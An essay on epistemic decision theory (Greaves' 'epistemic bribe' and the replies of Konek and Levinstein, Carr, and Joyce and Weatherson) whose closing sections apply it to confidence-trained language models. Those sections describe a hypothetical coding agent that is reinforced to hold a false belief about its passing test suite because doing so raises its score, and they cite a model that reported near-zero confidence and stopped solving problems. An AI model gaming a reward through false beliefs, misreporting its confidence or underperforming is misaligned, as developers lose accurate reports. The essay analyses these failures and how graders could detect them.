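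*Accuracy and the Imps* (Joyce and Weatherson, 2019) gives Emily's average squared error over the eleven propositions as 10/44, or about 0.23, if she believes her eyes, and 1/11, or about 0.09, if she adopts the absurd belief. Greaves calls this an "epistemic bribe". Even a partial move towards the absurd belief lowers her expected error. With credence y in the visible child and accurate credences in the rest, her expected total error is 1 + 3y − 1.5y², which falls continuously from 2.5 to 1 as y drops from 1 to 0. This result depends on the number of children in the summerhouse. With three, she should believe her eyes, with four, every credence does equally well, and with five or more, the absurd belief gives the lowest expected error.

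### Counting what a belief brings about

Greaves considers versions of epistemic decision theory that account for such effects. The causal version rates a credence by the accuracy that adopting it would cause. The evidential version rates it by the accuracy one should expect after learning that one has adopted it. The two can disagree when a belief and a fact have a common cause. For example, if an inborn trait made people both confident and good at jumping, confidence would be evidence of a successful jump but would not contribute to it. Only the evidential version would count that evidence in favor of being confident.

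In these cases the beliefs themselves cause the outcomes, so both versions make the same recommendations: 0 or 1 for Bob, 0.5 for Alice and taking the bribe for Emily. According to Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, Greaves thinks the verdict on Bob is right. The verdict on Emily is harder to accept, since she has conclusive evidence that a child is in front of her. Greaves took her case to show that a theory with accuracy as its only goal can't capture what people ordinarily mean by a rational belief.

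Earlier work had missed the problem because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the standard accuracy arguments treat beliefs and the state of the world as independent. They compare credences even in worlds where nobody could hold them, such as one where Bob is certain he will fall and then lands safely.

### Fitting the world or making it fit

Konek and Levinstein, in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, defend accuracy as the goal but deny that Emily should take the bribe. They start from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a man who shops from a list while a detective writes down what he buys. If the list has butter on it and the man buys margarine, he has made a mistake in his shopping. If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notebook, and the way to correct it is to change the notebook rather than the shopping.

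They argue that credences are like the notebook. We judge the act of adopting a credence by what it causes, but the state of having one by how well it fits the world as it is. For someone who cares only about accuracy, taking the bribe is therefore a good act that leads to an irrational state.

To test a state, they hold the chances fixed at the values the current credence produces and check whether a different credence would fit those chances better.

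- **Leap.** At a credence of 0.3, Bob's chance is 0.3. Measured against that chance, his own credence has an expected error of 0.21 and certainty of success has 0.70, so he has no reason to prefer another state. The same holds at every credence, and all of them are rational.
- **Promotion.** At a credence of 0.3, Alice's chance is 0.7. Her own credence has an expected error of 0.37, against 0.21 for a credence of 0.7. But if she moved to 0.7, her chance would drop to 0.3. Only at 0.5 is there nothing better.
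- **Imps.** Once Emily has taken the bribe, all eleven children are outside, and believing in all of them would have an error of 0 instead of her 1. So she is in a state she ought to reject. She can't profit from knowing this, because if she did start believing in all eleven, each summerhouse child would have only an even chance of coming out and her expected error would be 5.

The credences that pass are the fixed points from the previous section, applied to beliefs. I find the verdict on Emily convincing, but the argument for it needs an extra principle. A bribed Emily gives no credence to the child being on the grass, so she expects her own credences to be the most accurate available. Konek and Levinstein therefore require her to defer to the chances she knows about whenever her credences conflict with them. They admit that this principle isn't fully general, because it would give the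 wrong answer if the imps bribed her to be wrong about the chances themselves.

Their account can also make every credence a person could have irrational. This happens if Alice is sure to get the promotion when her credence that she will get it is below one half, and sure not to get it otherwise. Konek and Levinstein accept this result, and think the world sometimes makes rationality impossible. They compare the case to a machine with two buttons that detects your preferences and always pays more for the button you like less.

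### Is accuracy still the goal?

Carr doubts that anyone who refuses the bribe can still claim to be aiming at accuracy. Her example has the structure of Leap. A reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of doing a handstand will equal your credence that you'll manage it. Suppose your credence conditional on this information was 0.5. Under conditionalization, the standard rule for updating on evidence, you should now adopt 0.5. But if you count how your belief affects your chance of success, you should be certain one way or the other.

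She gives three reasons why the evidence permits 0.5. You may have good evidence that you tend to stay unsure in these situations. The teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure. And it would be strange if the same evidence supported certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between.

So if we count the effects of beliefs, we really are pursuing accuracy, but we have to give up conditionalization and perhaps even coherence. Carr describes a variant, based on work by Michael Caie, in which you will do the handstand exactly when your credence that you will do it is at most 0.5. The best coherent option is to assign 0.5 to success and 0.5 to failure, for a total squared error of 0.5. Assigning 0.5 to success and 0 to failure halves that error, but it is incoherent because the two credences don't add up to 1.

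If we instead ignore the effects of beliefs, we keep the familiar rules but can no longer justify them by accuracy. With a prior of 0.5, the standard calculation gives an expected error of 0.5 for being certain of success and 0.25 for staying at 0.5. Yet you know that if you were certain, you would succeed and your error would be 0. So the calculation doesn't measure how accurate your belief would turn out to be. Carr still prefers to keep the rules, and concludes that they need a justification other than accuracy.

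Carr points out that no accuracy measure is proper if the expected score includes the effects of the belief itself. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in the handstand expects an error of 0.21 if they keep that credence and none if they become certain. Switching to the log score wouldn't help, because it also gives its best score to certainty in something true.

Konek and Levinstein reply with an analogy to choosing a birthday present. You could guarantee that your partner gets what she wants by buying socks and slipping her a pill that makes her want socks. Choosing a present based on what she already wants is less reliable but better, because the present is supposed to fit the desire. Similarly, they say, rational credences achieve accuracy by fitting the world.

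This answer works well for Emily but less well for Bob. If he goes from 0.5 to certainty with no new evidence, only because certainty scores better, he has done something very like giving his partner the pill, yet his final state passes their test. To rule this out, they would need a constraint on how he got there, such as conditionalization, and their account of states doesn't provide one. By adding "in the right way", they also concede part of Carr's point, since accuracy alone no longer separates good policies from bad ones.

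### What else Emily gets wrong

Joyce and Weatherson argue that Emily only seems to gain from the bribe because Greaves counts eleven propositions and leaves out everything else that Emily must then believe.

The bribe worsens Emily's credence in the proposition that the visible child and the first summerhouse child are either both outside or both not. Before the bribe, her credence is 0.5, which is the proposition's chance. Afterwards the proposition is certainly true, and she is certain that it's false. Her credences in other combinations improve, such as the proposition that the first two summerhouse children both come out. Eleven propositions allow 2,048 complete descriptions of who is outside. Each set of these descriptions is also a proposition, and Emily's credences commit her to a credence in it. Joyce and Weatherson count all 2^2,048 of these propositions.

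| Propositions counted | Emily believes her eyes | Emily takes the bribe |
|---|---|---|
| The eleven about single children | 0.23 | **0.09** |
| Every combination of them | **0.25** | 0.50 |

After the bribe, Emily is exactly right about half of the combinations and exactly wrong about the other half, which is the worst average any coherent set of credences can have. Adding more children wouldn't make the bribe worthwhile, because the honest average never rises above 0.25. The result also holds for a wide range of proper scoring rules besides the Brier score.

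The choice of which questions to score matters in ordinary forecasting too. In one of their examples, Ankita expects a single storm, with a 75% chance of Wednesday and a 25% chance of Thursday. Bojan forecasts no rain all week. The storm comes on Thursday. If each day is scored separately, Bojan does better, with a total error of 1 against Ankita's 1.125, although she predicted a storm and he didn't. If the forecasts are also scored on whether it rains at all that week, Bojan's error rises to 2 while Ankita's stays the same.

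According to Joyce and Weatherson, this shows only that nobody should become certain of a detailed falsehood to gain accuracy. It doesn't rule out gaining accuracy through a smaller error. Suppose Ankita has credences of 0.9 and 0.5 in two propositions, which match their chances. If she raises the 0.9 to 0.91, the second proposition's chance becomes 1, and she can be certain of it. Her expected total error on the two drops from 0.34 to 0.09. If the two were independent before, her average error over every combination of them also falls, from about 0.15 to 0.045.

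Joyce and Weatherson leave this case open, but they suggest that the sensible rule is to have the credences that best track the truth now, rather than the ones that cause the most accuracy. Konek and Levinstein hold a similar view on this.

### Which trades can a training run make?

Nothing in training on a scoring rule rules out such trades. Reinforcement learning compares the scores that responses actually earned, so by default it follows the causal version of the theory. If a false belief leads to a higher total score, training reinforces whatever produced it.

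The RLCR reward, which adds a point for success to the Brier score, favors different reports in different cases. In Leap, the expected reward is x − x(1 − x) = x², which is highest at full confidence. Bob knows he will make the jump, says so, and makes it, which seems unobjectionable. In Promotion, the expected reward is 2x − 3x², which is highest at x = 1/3. Alice's true chance would then be 2/3, so if her credence had moved with her report, the report would be sincere but wrong.

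Fit-only training, which treats the outcome as fixed while it adjusts the credence, behaves more like Konek and Levinstein's test. It would move Alice's credence to 0.5 and restore Emily's belief that there is a child on the grass. In Leap, it doesn't push Bob's credence up or down on average. Each success raises his credence and each failure lowers it, so with steps of a constant size the credence moves up and down at random until it gets stuck near 0 or 1. If it starts at 0.3, there is a 70% chance that it ends with Bob certain to fail.

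A trade is possible only if the belief affects something the grader checks. In RLCR, the grader checks whether the model's answer is correct, and a model with low confidence might stop working sooner. The rest of the model's computation plays the role of the imps who read Emily's mind. The steering experiment on Gemma 3 27B gives some evidence that internal confidence affects behavior.

An Imps-style trade also needs several reports that share one reward. Suppose a coding agent reports the probability that its test suite is passing now and the probability that each of its next ten edits will work. The suite is passing. If the agent believes this, half of its edits will work, but if it believes the suite is broken, it will check everything so carefully that all ten will work. Summed over the eleven reports, the squared error is 2.5 for the accurate belief and 1 for the false one. GRPO would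 reinforce the false belief and the report that goes with it. Giving each report credit only for its own error would remove the direct incentive, because the false report about the suite would then lose a point without gaining any credit for the edits.

Joyce and Weatherson's full remedy isn't practical, since no grader can ask 2 to the power 2,048 questions, but a few of them would be enough. Suppose the grader also asks for the probability that the suite is passing *and* the first edit works, and likewise for the second and third edits. An agent that thinks the suite is broken has to answer 0 each time, and is wrong about all three. Its total error becomes 4, against 3.25 for the accurate agent. With only two such questions, the totals would be equal.

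This works only if the agent is coherent. Emily is coherent by assumption, but a language model could write 0 for the suite and 1 for each combination, and keep its total error at 1. Damani and colleagues' model was incoherent on unfamiliar datasets, where its confidences in competing answers added up to more than 1.

Unlike Bob, Alice and Emily, models can also choose the proposition. A model that answers "banana" with a confidence of 0 can be sincere. The philosophical replies all take the propositions as given, so none of them rules this out, and the reward for correct answers has to do so instead.

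### Does training the report change the credence?

This matters for a model's beliefs only if rewarding its stated confidence also changes its underlying credence. The most direct test is to train only the stated number and then examine the rest of the model's behavior. Several studies come close to doing this.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained only the confidence, and Damani and colleagues tried a version of the same approach. Accuracy hardly changed in either case, so a model can learn to report quite different confidence levels without its answers getting noticeably worse. But a credence can fall from 0.9 to 0.6 without changing which answer the model considers most likely, so stable accuracy doesn't show whether training changed the model's credences or only its reports.

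Agreement among repeated answers is a somewhat better indicator of belief, and by that measure Eikema and colleagues' training left beliefs mostly unchanged. But their training imitated targets taken from the model's own agreement rates, so it put little pressure on the model's credence to change. Guo and colleagues trained against outcomes, but their reward depended on the answer as well as the stated confidence. They found that most of the change in token probabilities was at the confidence digit, but a changed credence might also first appear there.

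The only striking sign of a wider effect is the model in Li, Wu and colleagues' study of early confidence that stated confidences near 0 and stopped solving problems. This matches the other way to get a perfect score in Leap, which is to expect failure and then fail. Training on confidence can therefore affect how a model answers, but here it may have done so without changing what the model believed.

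The results on accuracy, agreement and token probabilities are consistent with both explanations. None of the studies tested whether the trained model's decisions to answer or abstain had changed in line with its new reported confidence.

How a developer could catch a bad trade depends on whether training changed only the agent's report or also its credence. Suppose the coding agent states a probability of 0 that its passing test suite is passing. If training changed only the report, a reliable independent estimate of the agent's credence would differ from it. If training changed the credence too, the estimate would match the report, and the developer would find the error only by running the tests.
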